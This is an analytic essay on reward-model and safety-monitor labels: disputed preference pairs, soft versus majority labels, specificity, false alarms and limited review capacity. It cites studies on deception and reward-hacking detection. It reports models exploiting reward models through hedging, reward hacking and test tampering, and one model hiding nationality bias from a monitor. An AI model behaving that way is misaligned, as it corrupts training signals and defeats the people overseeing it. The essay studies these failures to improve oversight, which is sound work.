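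An adjudicator can still favour a feature of the responses, such as length. If the adjudicator triples the odds that the longer response wins, an ideal reward model adds log 3, or 1.10 points, to the longer response's score relative to the shorter one's. It then predicts that the longer of two equally good responses will win 75% of the time. When an adjudicator of scans tripled the odds of a positive label, every scan's odds rose by the same factor, so a new threshold corrected the error. A preference for length instead changes the ranking, because it raises long responses' scores relative to short ones'.

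Disputed pairs may also leave out some kinds of response. The responses in these pairs tend to be of similar quality, but a chain of close comparisons can reveal large differences. Suppose seven drafts are ranked from best to worst, and 60% of annotators prefer each draft to the next. The reward gap is 0.41 at each step and 2.43 between the first draft and the last, so the model correctly predicts that annotators would prefer the first to the last 92% of the time. But a chain can't include a kind of response that loses every comparison without dispute. If all annotators reject fluent answers that invent their sources, few such answers appear in disputed pairs, and the reward model may score them highly for their fluency.

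### Equal scores for equally good responses

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose counterparts to sensitivity and specificity. They assume that quality comes in whole steps, so several responses to a prompt can be exactly equally good.

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the reward model scores response *a* above response *b*, given that *a* is better.
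- **Specificity** is the probability that the reward model gives *a* and *b* the same score, given that they are equally good.

A false alarm here means that the reward model gives different scores to two equally good responses. Two scores with many decimal places almost never match, so Viswanathan and colleagues count them as tied if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability, much as a higher threshold does for a classifier.

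One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the candidate answers are correct and two are wrong; there are several correct answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly less than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. With a tolerance of 3 points, its discriminative ability on this prompt was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%.

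Reward-model benchmarks rarely detect when a model gives equally good responses different scores, because nearly all their test pairs have a winner. A reward model can have this fault and still rank every pair with a winner correctly. Suppose each step of quality is worth 1 point, and the reward model adds an error of between −0.5 and 0.5 that depends on the response. The errors are too small to put a worse response above a better one, so at zero tolerance, where any difference in scores counts as a preference, discriminative ability is 100%. But equally good responses almost never get equal scores, so specificity is 0.

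If the errors are spread evenly over that range, a tolerance of *t* points gives

specificity = *t*(2 − *t*)

discriminative ability = 1 − *t*²/2

for responses one step apart. At a tolerance of 0.1, these come to 19% and 99.5%. Their average never exceeds 83%, whatever the tolerance. If a developer could sort the scores into the right groups and give each group one score, both would be 100%.

The argument depends on quality coming in discrete steps. Viswanathan and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences. If quality varied continuously, there would be no exact ties, and specificity would depend on how large a difference users are willing to ignore.

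### Training only on three-to-two pairs

Suppose five annotators judge a pair independently and each prefers A with probability *q*. If they split three to two, the majority label favours A with probability *q*, as with disputed scans. An ideal reward model trained only on majority labels from such pairs therefore learns the correct reward gap.

Soft labels behave differently. The target is 0.6 when A wins the vote and 0.4 when B wins it, so the average target is

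0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

When *q* is 0.9, the average target is 0.58, so the learned gap is 0.32 (log(0.58/0.42)) instead of 2.20 (log(0.9/0.1)). The table compares the gaps that an ideal model would learn.

| Share preferring A (*q*) | All pairs, soft labels | All pairs, majority labels | 3–2 pairs, majority labels | 3–2 pairs, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
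| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.75 | 2.20 | 0.32 |

When the developer trains on all pairs, soft labels give the correct gaps and majority labels exaggerate them. Selection reverses this. The responses keep their order in every column, but no gap in the last column can exceed 0.41, even if every annotator would prefer A. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, that column's model would treat every pair as a tie, so its specificity would be 100% and its discriminative ability would be 0. This is the opposite of the claimed pattern, and lowering the tolerance would correct it.

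In practice, reward models are trained on a limited number of pairs, often only once on each, and a large network can memorise them. If each pair is labelled with the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's score and the loser's grows, from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so training always pushes the gap wider. When two responses are equally good, chance decides the winner of a three-to-two vote, but the network still learns to score the winner much higher. It may do so by relying on any feature that distinguishes the winner, such as length or a bulleted list. If that feature also affects scores on new prompts, specificity falls.

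Such pairs would dominate the training data. Five annotators split three to two on 63% of pairs with *q* = 0.5, but on only 8% of pairs with *q* = 0.9.

A soft label of 0.6 limits the damage because its loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41. At a gap of 5, the loss would be 2.0, three times that minimum. But among three-to-two pairs, a soft label contains no more information than a majority label, since 0.6 always replaces 1 and 0.4 always replaces 0. The soft label makes a mistaken preference smaller without showing which preferences are mistaken. Some of that protection may disappear later, because common training methods rescale rewards within each batch of responses, which enlarges small gaps.

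This derivation shows how disputed pairs could lower specificity, but not that they do. The experiments below trained on full datasets or tested existing reward models, and none trained a reward model on disputed pairs alone.

### Popular reward models and a remedy

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which some prompts have several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated score gaps of up to 10% of the spread as ties.

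They also tested a remedy that requires no retraining. It scores each response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's internal units switched off, and uses the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then groups responses whose scores are probably close together and replaces each score with its group's rank, counting up from 1 for the lowest.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Specificity, original | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
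|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models were good at recognising better responses, but they gave different scores to more than half of the equally good ones. The remedy raised specificity in every case. Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest, which is fair for the Skywork models, but the share of real differences that GRM missed rose from 3% to 17%. The remedy seems to do more than widen the tolerance. The researchers had chosen the 10% tolerance because it gave the original scores their best average in most settings.

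The fault matters in reinforcement learning, where an AI system generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors don't average out as they would if they varied randomly. The system can therefore learn to favor whichever of several equally good responses the reward model overrates.

Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a reward model on deliberately flawed comparisons. In 80% of the pairs, one response followed the user's instructions and the other did not. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct, but the winner used hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the reward model's scores got better at following instructions at first, but then it hedged more and more and its instruction-following deteriorated. It answered one riddle with "a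 Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and kept most of the gain in instruction-following. When only 10% of the pairs favored hedging, instruction-following still deteriorated, but less.

These hedging labels were consistent, whereas real annotators would disagree about equally correct responses. If annotators had no overall preference about hedging, they would choose the hedged response half the time, and a model with enough data would learn to ignore hedging. The experiment therefore shows the effect a shared preference can have, even when it affects only a fifth of the pairs.

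They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of the four popular reward models and compared the original scores with the grouped ones. The grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold when each result is based on three runs. One of the 14 is a mathematics test on which the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouped scores. At least one run failed badly, which made the standard deviation so large that the drop did not count as a clear difference. Some of the gains over the original scores were still losses compared with the model before training. With GRM's scores and a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, mathematics accuracy was 39.5% with the original scores and 45.9% with grouped ones, but it had been 47.2%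 before training.

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the fault to imperfect training and to preferences that reflect personal context, subjective interpretation or bias. They mention differences between annotators as a potential cause but do not test this. Their results therefore show that popular reward models have the fault, but not that disputed labels caused it.

### Soft and majority labels on four datasets

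Fang and colleagues used four datasets in which several people or AI judges had voted on each pair. They trained otherwise identical Bradley–Terry models on either the vote shares (soft labels) or the majority's choice. The model trained on soft labels had smaller gaps, as the derivation predicts for training on all pairs.

They tested the models on RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have a clear winner, and on PPE Preference, which contains people's choices between chatbot responses. These are the results of a 3-billion-parameter model on three of the datasets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

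| Training data | RewardBench Brier score, soft | RewardBench Brier score, majority | PPE accuracy, soft | PPE accuracy, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.209 | 0.194 | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.169 | 0.178 | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| PersonalLLM | 0.209 | 0.245 | 59.2% | 59.5% |

Neither majority labels nor soft labels consistently produced more accurate reward models. On RewardBench, majority labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels after training on MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower accuracy after training on HelpSteer3 (77.7% against 79.4%). Soft labels usually led to better probabilities, as they did for classifiers of emotion in text. Accuracy on these benchmarks measures only how well a model tells better responses from worse ones, so it can't show whether soft labels improved specificity.

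Fang and colleagues also tested the reward models in use, and found a larger difference in one of two tests. In the first, a small language model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and a much larger reward model scored the choices in place of human judges. Reward models trained on soft and majority labels did about equally well. In the second, they used the reward models to train the language model by reinforcement learning, and the version trained with the majority-label reward model soon deteriorated. This fits the idea that exaggerated gaps do little harm to a single choice, but that a language model can exploit them over prolonged training. However, the tests covered only one dataset and one small language model, and the larger reward model makes errors of its own.

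Fang and colleagues do not think soft labels are enough. The gap between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores does not show whether people are divided or nearly indifferent. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer A, choosing it 90% of the time, and the other 40% prefer B just as strongly. The share of votes for A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58, and the gap is 0.32. The gap would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 58% of the time.

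Their alternative gives each response both an average score and a variance, so that a response can be uncertain or divisive. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average score and standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The researchers therefore add two rough judgements of each response: whether it exceeds a low standard and whether it exceeds a high one. If the standards are at 0 and 1 point, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second must have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

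When one AI judge supplied these judgements for MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, well above either kind of label alone. Accuracy on people's choices in PPE Preference was 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for ordinary soft labels. Part of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from copying the judge's standards. Choices between responses improved when the researchers penalised responses with a high variance. The penalty is a sensible precaution against unreliable scores, but it also counts against responses that many people love and many others dislike.

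### Plural preferences and mistaken ones

Fang and colleagues start from the view that people with different backgrounds want different responses, so a majority label discards what the minority wanted. Viswanathan and colleagues treat at least some preferences as artefacts. They argue that if two responses are equally useful, people should on average choose each equally often, and that a reward model should not learn any departure from that.

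Practical experience reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) supports the second view. The team assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and found many in which neither response was really better. In some, the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. The team discarded a pair when annotators could not tell which response was better.

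In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious patterns, such as the format of the text. One would expect this if the conflicting labels cancelled the influence of content and left format as the most useful remaining clue. Writing down in advance what a good response to each prompt required seemed to prevent the problem. They give no figures for either observation and describe both as under-studied, so these findings are mainly a reason to run the experiment properly.

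They have better evidence that many recorded preferences are wrong. Their filter rejected about 14 million pairs. They reversed the labels of the rejected pairs that the filter judged to be the wrong way round, then added these pairs to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals. Reversing a legitimate minority preference should not make it more useful. But the result is weak evidence about human disagreement, because most of these labels came from AI systems. The team had set aside the human-labelled pairs for an earlier and more careful stage.

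Their tests of human annotation are more relevant. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised an initial reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding a description of what the user probably wanted increased the gain to 1.1 points, and allowing search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. Much of the annotators' error in preference labels thus seems to come from missing information, which a developer can supply. Annotators without AI tools matched the team's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

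These results are limited evidence against the plural view, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues note that the pairs in the benchmarks they examined have a strong preference signal, so the benchmarks mainly test whether a model has learned clear preferences and hardly test how it handles contested ones. They also told annotators to apply set criteria instead of their own tastes, and they acknowledge that this may fail to capture minority preferences. Discarding ambiguous pairs also did little to improve specificity. In Viswanathan and colleagues' test, specificity was 45.2% for Skywork V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on the filtered data, and 42.4% for its predecessor.

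The two views are partly about different pairs. Some disputes have a right answer, such as whether Djokovic or Farah won Wimbledon or whether some code runs, and a reward model doesn't need to preserve the wrong choice. A dispute over whether advice to a grieving person should be frank or gentle may have no right answer, and then the minority's choice is worth keeping. Having the same annotators judge a pair again can help distinguish the two kinds of dispute, as it can for other labels. Letting annotators mark two responses as equally good would also help, because annotators who are indifferent would use that option and those who disagree with each other would not.

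### False acceptance under optimisation

A reward model's errors affect the AI system it is used to train. Suppose 20% of a system's responses are good and the reward model accepts 95% of those. If it also accepts 5% of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 responses it accepts 190 good and 40 bad, so 83% of the accepted responses are good. If it instead accepts 30% of the bad ones, it accepts 240 of them, and only 44% of the accepted responses are good. Discriminating users would notice the difference, even though the reward model still accepts 95% of the good responses.

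The outcome depends on which bad responses the reward model accepts. Suppose the developer trains the system to produce responses in the same proportions as the accepted ones, then repeats the process. In one case, every bad response has a 30% chance of acceptance. In the other, the reward model accepts all bad responses with a certain feature, such as heavy hedging, and rejects all other bad responses. At the start, 30% of bad responses have this feature.

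| Share of good responses | 5% accepted at random | 30% accepted at random | 30% accepted because of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 83% | 44% | 44% |
| After two rounds | 99% | 71% | 43% |
| After three rounds | 99.9% | 89% | 42% |

Random false acceptances slow the improvement but do not prevent it. When false acceptances depend on a feature, improvement stops after the first round, because the remaining bad responses all have the feature and the reward model accepts them all. The share of good responses then slowly falls, because the reward model still rejects 5% of them. Real training is less regular, but results in the hedging experiment similarly improved at first and then declined.

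The third column is the main concern with disputed pairs. An over-fitted reward model that has learned to favour length or format makes its errors on responses with that feature, and a system can learn to trigger those errors. A developer could not detect them from the reward model's overall false acceptance rate, and would need to compare scores for responses that are equally good but differ in length, format or tone.

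### Judges with similar F1 scores and different errors

Some developers replace comparisons with a language model that accepts or rejects a response on each of several written criteria. False alarms then have their ordinary meaning, as they do for monitors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such judges on 624 claims with cited sources. The researchers had inserted errors into about 60% of the claims. Each judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

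Two of the judges had nearly the same F1 score for factual support but made very different errors. The false acceptance rates below follow from the published F1 scores, each judge's rate of rejecting supported claims, and the share of claims that were truly supported (18.4%). They are consistent with the published kappas.

| Judge | F1 | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported |
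|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 82% | 14% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 53% | 2% | 84% |

A developer choosing between the two judges by F1 would see almost no difference. Training on the first judge's decisions would reward about 71 unsupported claims and 94 supported ones. Training on the second judge's decisions would reward only about 12 unsupported claims, but it would also deny reward to 54 of the 115 supported ones. Leung and colleagues suggest that a system trained by a lenient judge may learn to exploit it, and one trained by a strict judge may learn to cite too little or to hedge.

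Excessive strictness was more common than excessive leniency. The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, but most judges also rejected a substantial share of the well-supported claims. All eight accepted fewer sources as relevant than were marked relevant in the reference labels. These results come from one long document that the researchers had deliberately filled with errors, so the rates may differ on ordinary reports.

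The study also has disputed labels, but the disputes were between the six language models that proposed the reference labels. They disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, and a person settled those. On the disputed decisions about relevance, every judge's F1 fell, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropping from 0.70 to 0.42. On those about factual support, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.78, possibly because a larger share of the disputed claims were supported. F1 tends to rise when positives are more common.

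Many of the disputes about relevance arose because the instructions asked both whether a source discussed the same topic as the claim and whether it provided supporting information. For example, a calculus page that defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum is on topic for the claim that it is a finite sum, but contradicts that claim. The models disagreed about sources like this. A soft label would have recorded their disagreement as a difference of opinion about relevance, when a clearer question might have removed it.

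## Oversight labels: safety judgements, monitors and false alarms

Oversight labels are closer to medical labels than preference pairs are. An annotator usually reads an AI system's answer, or a record of its actions, and decides whether it was acceptable. The label is therefore yes or no, and "positive" has a fixed meaning, such as harmful or false. Another expert often settles disputes. Serious harm is also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users discuss explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale*. A lenient label rule, an adjudicator who favours positive labels or a change in class balance can therefore lower a monitor's specificity, as it can for a classifier of medical scans.

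A monitor in use can also create a training set of selected cases. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. People see only the interactions that appear problematic, so retraining such a monitor on their verdicts would use only suspicious cases. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended use.

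### Factual errors in medical answers

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) describes one such selected set in detail. Cecil and Freedman collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided them into sections. At least two first-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training or AI researchers) checked each of 1,741 sections for factual errors. The annotators disagreed on 402 sections and agreed on the other 1,339, of which they judged only six to contain an error.

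The researchers also had an AI judge, GPT-5, look for errors. They then sent 834 sections to adjudication, including the 402 disputed ones and 389 that only the judge had flagged. Medical experts found an error in 692, found none in 120 and split on 22. Fact checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found an error in 596, found none in 172 and split on 66.

Two or more people judged some of the sections, so agreement within each group can be compared. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but allows any number of annotators. The alpha for fact checkers can be calculated from the published counts.

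| Group | Both found an error | Neither did | Disagreed | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 313 pairs | 10,859 | 2,045 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Medical experts | 90 pairs | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Fact checkers | 118 pairs | 19 | 66 | 67% | 0.15 |

The medical experts' alpha is close to zero because they found errors in nearly everything. Two people who each marked a random 89% of sections as wrong would agree 80% of the time.

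In the same counts, experts agreed less often on "no error" labels than on "error" labels. When one medical expert found an error, the second agreed 89% of the time, but when one found no error, the second agreed only 15% of the time. For fact checkers, the figures were 78% and 37%. A classifier has to learn when not to raise an alarm from the negative labels, which are scarce and unreliable in this pool.

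The procedure favoured finding errors. Medical experts first judged a section without help and reported an error 65% of the time. They then read comments from the annotators and the AI judge about possible errors, and reported an error in another 20% of cases. Cecil and Freedman counted a section as wrong if the expert reported an error at either step, so the comments could add errors but never remove them. They acknowledge that a persuasive but incorrect comment could mislead an expert. Still, experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, so the first-pass annotators had missed some important mistakes.

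The choice of reference labels completely changes how the AI judge appears to perform:

| Reference labels | Judge's precision | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on which first-pass annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, with medical experts' rulings added | 90% | 71% |
| The same, with fact checkers' rulings added | 90% | 80% |

Almost every flag was a false alarm according to the first-pass labels, but the medical experts confirmed most of the flags. Individual first-pass annotators caught only about 20% of the errors that either group of adjudicators recognised. The 90% figure overstates the judge's performance, because the judge's flags helped decide which sections went to adjudication. In nine new runs of the same model, median precision against the medical experts' labels was 82%.

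### Training on the adjudicated sections alone

Cecil and Freedman did not train a classifier on the adjudicated sections, so the effect of doing so has to be inferred. The medical experts ruled that 85% of the settled sections in the pool contained an error. If the sections that nobody sent to adjudication are nearly all correct, about 40% of the whole collection contained an error. In that case, the pool contains almost every section with an error but only 12% of the correct ones, so a section with an error was about 8.5 times as likely to enter the pool as a correct one.

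If the text does not show which correct sections will look suspicious, a classifier trained on the pool would overstate the odds of an error by a factor of 8.5. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every section with more than about a 10% chance of containing an error. It would catch more errors but raise many more false alarms, and dividing its odds by 8.5 would reverse both effects. If a tenth of the unexamined sections contained undetected errors, the factor would be about 7.

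The text probably gives some indication, since the AI judge chose many of the sections by reading them. In that case, the pool mostly lacks plainly correct sections, and a new threshold might not be enough. In some networks trained on other tasks, scores for unfamiliar text drifted towards the average training label. If this classifier's scores did the same, they would drift towards 0.85, and it would flag plainly correct sections too. A large language model that had already learned to recognise ordinary medical statements might avoid this.

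Testing on the same pool would hide the fault, because a program that flagged every section would be right 85% of the time. The remedy is to have the adjudicators also judge a random sample of the sections that nobody flagged. This would supply ordinary negatives for training and show how many errors everyone had missed.

### Psychiatrists and mental health responses

The medical experts were judging factual accuracy, but Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied judgements that may have no single correct answer. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, they independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

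The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than differences between raters or random error. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (whether the response was clear about the AI system's limits) to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor.

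Disagreement also varied with the type of harm a bad response might cause. The table gives the mean absolute deviation across raters, in points on the five-point scale.

| Potential harm | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
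| Encouraging avoidance | 0.492 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforcing obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforcing a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punishing behaviour linked to ADHD | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasise the psychiatrists' disagreement about suicide and self-harm, although they disagreed slightly more about hallucinations. The levels of disagreement about suicidal thoughts and ADHD differed by only 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26), so the psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every category.

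Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in clinical philosophy. In interviews after the ratings, one psychiatrist put avoiding direct harm first, another asked whether a response would encourage the user to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The third gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries because few reminded users that they were talking to an AI system. The first accepted a referral to professional help as enough, so the average of their two ratings reflects neither standard. The researchers argue that adjudication would force an expert to abandon a defensible philosophy, since no test can show which expert is right.

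The evidence is strong for boundaries, because accidental errors are very unlikely to produce 332 identical scores, but it is weaker for the other factors. With only three raters, the study cannot separate differences in philosophy from differences between individuals. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how many scores they would repeat. The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The third psychiatrist's average harm scores, which were above 4.7, could therefore mean that the responses seemed very safe or very dangerous.

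Even if the philosophical disagreement is real, a monitor must flag a response or let it pass. Soft labels only postpone that decision until someone sets the threshold. A written policy can settle part of the dispute. If it requires responses to state that the user is talking to an AI system, the first and third psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response complies, even if they disagree about the policy. OpenAI uses such guides to define the behaviour it wants in sensitive conversations. *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (The Star, 2025) reports that clinicians who rated the outputs of OpenAI's models still agreed only 71–77% of the time. If they accepted half of the outputs, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

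Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their framework before they start rating, and that strong disagreement lead to human review or more cautious behaviour. As with other referrals, the reviewer would need more information than the first raters had, such as the user's earlier messages.

### Conversational safety with a hundred raters

Three raters are too few to estimate a vote share. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation. The conversations were adversarial, meaning that people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one set of 350 conversations, they recruited 123 US raters balanced by age and ethnicity, and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation.

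Larger panels are less often unanimous, and with 104 raters almost every case counts as disputed. Even if only 10% of a large pool of raters would call a conversation unsafe, the chance that 104 raters drawn at random from it would all call it safe is less than one in 50,000. If developers keep only disputed cases, the cases they keep therefore depend partly on the size of the panel.

The rule for combining a single rater's answers into one label also matters. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and one "yes" was enough for a rater's label to be "unsafe". Even under this rule, the crowd was less strict than the company's trust and safety experts. The majority label and the expert label differed on 34% of the conversations, with only the experts choosing "unsafe" for 30% and only the crowd majority choosing it for 4%.

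The researchers intended about half of the sampled conversations to be unsafe. If the expert labels marked half as unsafe, the crowd's majority vote caught only 40% of the unsafe conversations and cleared 92% of the safe ones. A monitor trained on the crowd's labels would probably miss much of what the experts considered unsafe. If a developer instead kept only the conversations on which the crowd and expert labels differed, and trained on the expert labels, 88% of the training set would be labelled unsafe, and the monitor could easily raise too many false alarms.

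Where the experts and the crowd disagree, the experts are not necessarily correct, and the crowd may not have been careless. Aroyo and colleagues found that agreement differed between ethnic groups, and say researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from rater error. The sample contains a far higher share of unsafe conversations than ordinary traffic, so its rates do not predict a monitor's workload.

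### Labels for deception and reward hacking

Several recent papers report human agreement on deception and reward hacking, two behaviours that monitors should detect. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Most of the human checks are small, and no published study seems to have trained a monitor for either behaviour only on disputed labels.

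Agreement tends to be high when the question is narrow. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), an annotator who could not see the existing labels judged whether coding systems had taken a shortcut in 305 transcripts. The annotator matched the final labels 97% of the time, but only 78.5% of the time on the exact type of shortcut. Three experts who labelled 2,156 episodes for *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.847. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers judged whether a model had misled its user, and agreed on 92% of one set of 50 coding responses and 90% of another.

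Questions about intent can be harder to label consistently. *Four Bridges* (2026) had three annotators classify an AI agent's honesty in 24 runs of a game, and their alpha was 0.71. *DECOR* (2026) had two experts label deception in 600 scenarios. Their kappa was usually above 0.80 but fell to 0.554 for responses about education. These figures are far better than the psychiatrists' reliability, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

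Annotators can agree on a label that does not describe the behaviour a monitor should detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. In one case, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and used a monitor to penalise any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. Annotators could agree about what it wrote without knowing whether it had planned to hide its reasons or had merely acquired a habit.

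Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the model believes about its audience. They also warn that a model may be playing a fictional role, or that a prompt may have changed its beliefs instead of causing it to lie. More votes on the original transcript would not settle these questions.

Missing evidence can affect even simpler labels. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model tried to identify reward hacking from transcripts, without records of what happened on the host computer or how the score was produced. It missed 65% of the cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. This is worse than guessing, so the transcripts seem to have misled the model. If annotators use the computer's records but the monitor sees only the transcript, the monitor may be unable to learn the distinction they made.

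Some researchers recheck only part of their labels. For *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), a person and a language model classified messages in 12,960 trials and disagreed on 846. A second person labelled only those 846 and agreed with the first on 611, or 72%. This could not correct mistakes that both the first person and the model made in the other 12,114 trials. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a second model re-examined cases flagged as severe, which can remove false alarms but cannot find missed cases.

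Others drop unclear cases from the test. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that a deception monitor caught 88.9% of the responses that most annotators called deceptive and cleared 88.6% of those they called non-deceptive. These figures exclude items labelled "Unclear". About 68% of the remaining items were deceptive. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the same rates would produce about 128 false alarms for each deceptive response caught, even with the unclear cases still excluded.

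### The costs of each error

Lower specificity affects monitors and reward models differently, partly because the positive class is usually "harmful" for a monitor and "acceptable" for a reward model.

| | Harmless output judged harmful | Harmful output judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Wasted review time or blocked work | One harmful output gets through |
| Reward model | The system learns to avoid a good response | The system learns to repeat a bad one |

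If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a monitor should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Low specificity may therefore be a sensible choice, as it was for the ovarian tumour model. But this calculation holds only if someone can review every flag.

When review time is limited, false alarms can also cause misses. Suppose 100 of one million transcripts are harmful, a monitor flags 90 of those 100, and reviewers can read 500 flagged transcripts chosen at random.

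| Monitor's specificity | False alarms | Harmful transcripts that reviewers read |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 100 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 41 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 4 or 5 |

The monitor's own sensitivity is 90% in every row. Reviewers could avoid much of this loss, even with a threshold that is too low, by reading the highest-scoring transcripts first. This works only if the monitor ranks transcripts well, because a damaged ranking would put harmful ones far down the list. If the monitor blocks actions automatically, reading order makes no difference, and the monitor would block 10,000 harmless actions at 99% specificity.

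A reward model's false acceptances can be more damaging because training repeats them and optimisation can concentrate on whatever feature triggers them. The same danger arises when a developer trains a system on a monitor's verdicts. The monitor's misses would then reward harmful behaviour, and its false alarms would teach the system to avoid harmless behaviour, perhaps by refusing reasonable requests. A developer who trains a harm classifier on disputed cases should therefore decide how to use the classifier before deciding which errors are tolerable.

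### What transfers from medicine

The arithmetic of yes-or-no labels and the advice on testing both apply directly to oversight labels. That advice includes counting false alarms at a realistic prevalence and on cases that every annotator cleared.

The prediction that training on disputed cases will preserve sensitivity is less certain, because it is most plausible when positives differ mainly in degree. Harmful AI behaviour takes many unrelated forms, including invented facts, tampering with tests and encouragement of self-harm. A monitor trained only on disputed cases may miss test tampering so blatant that annotators always recognise it. However, a monitor built on a large language model may already recognise such cases. The tweet experiments are consistent with that possibility, but they did not test monitors.

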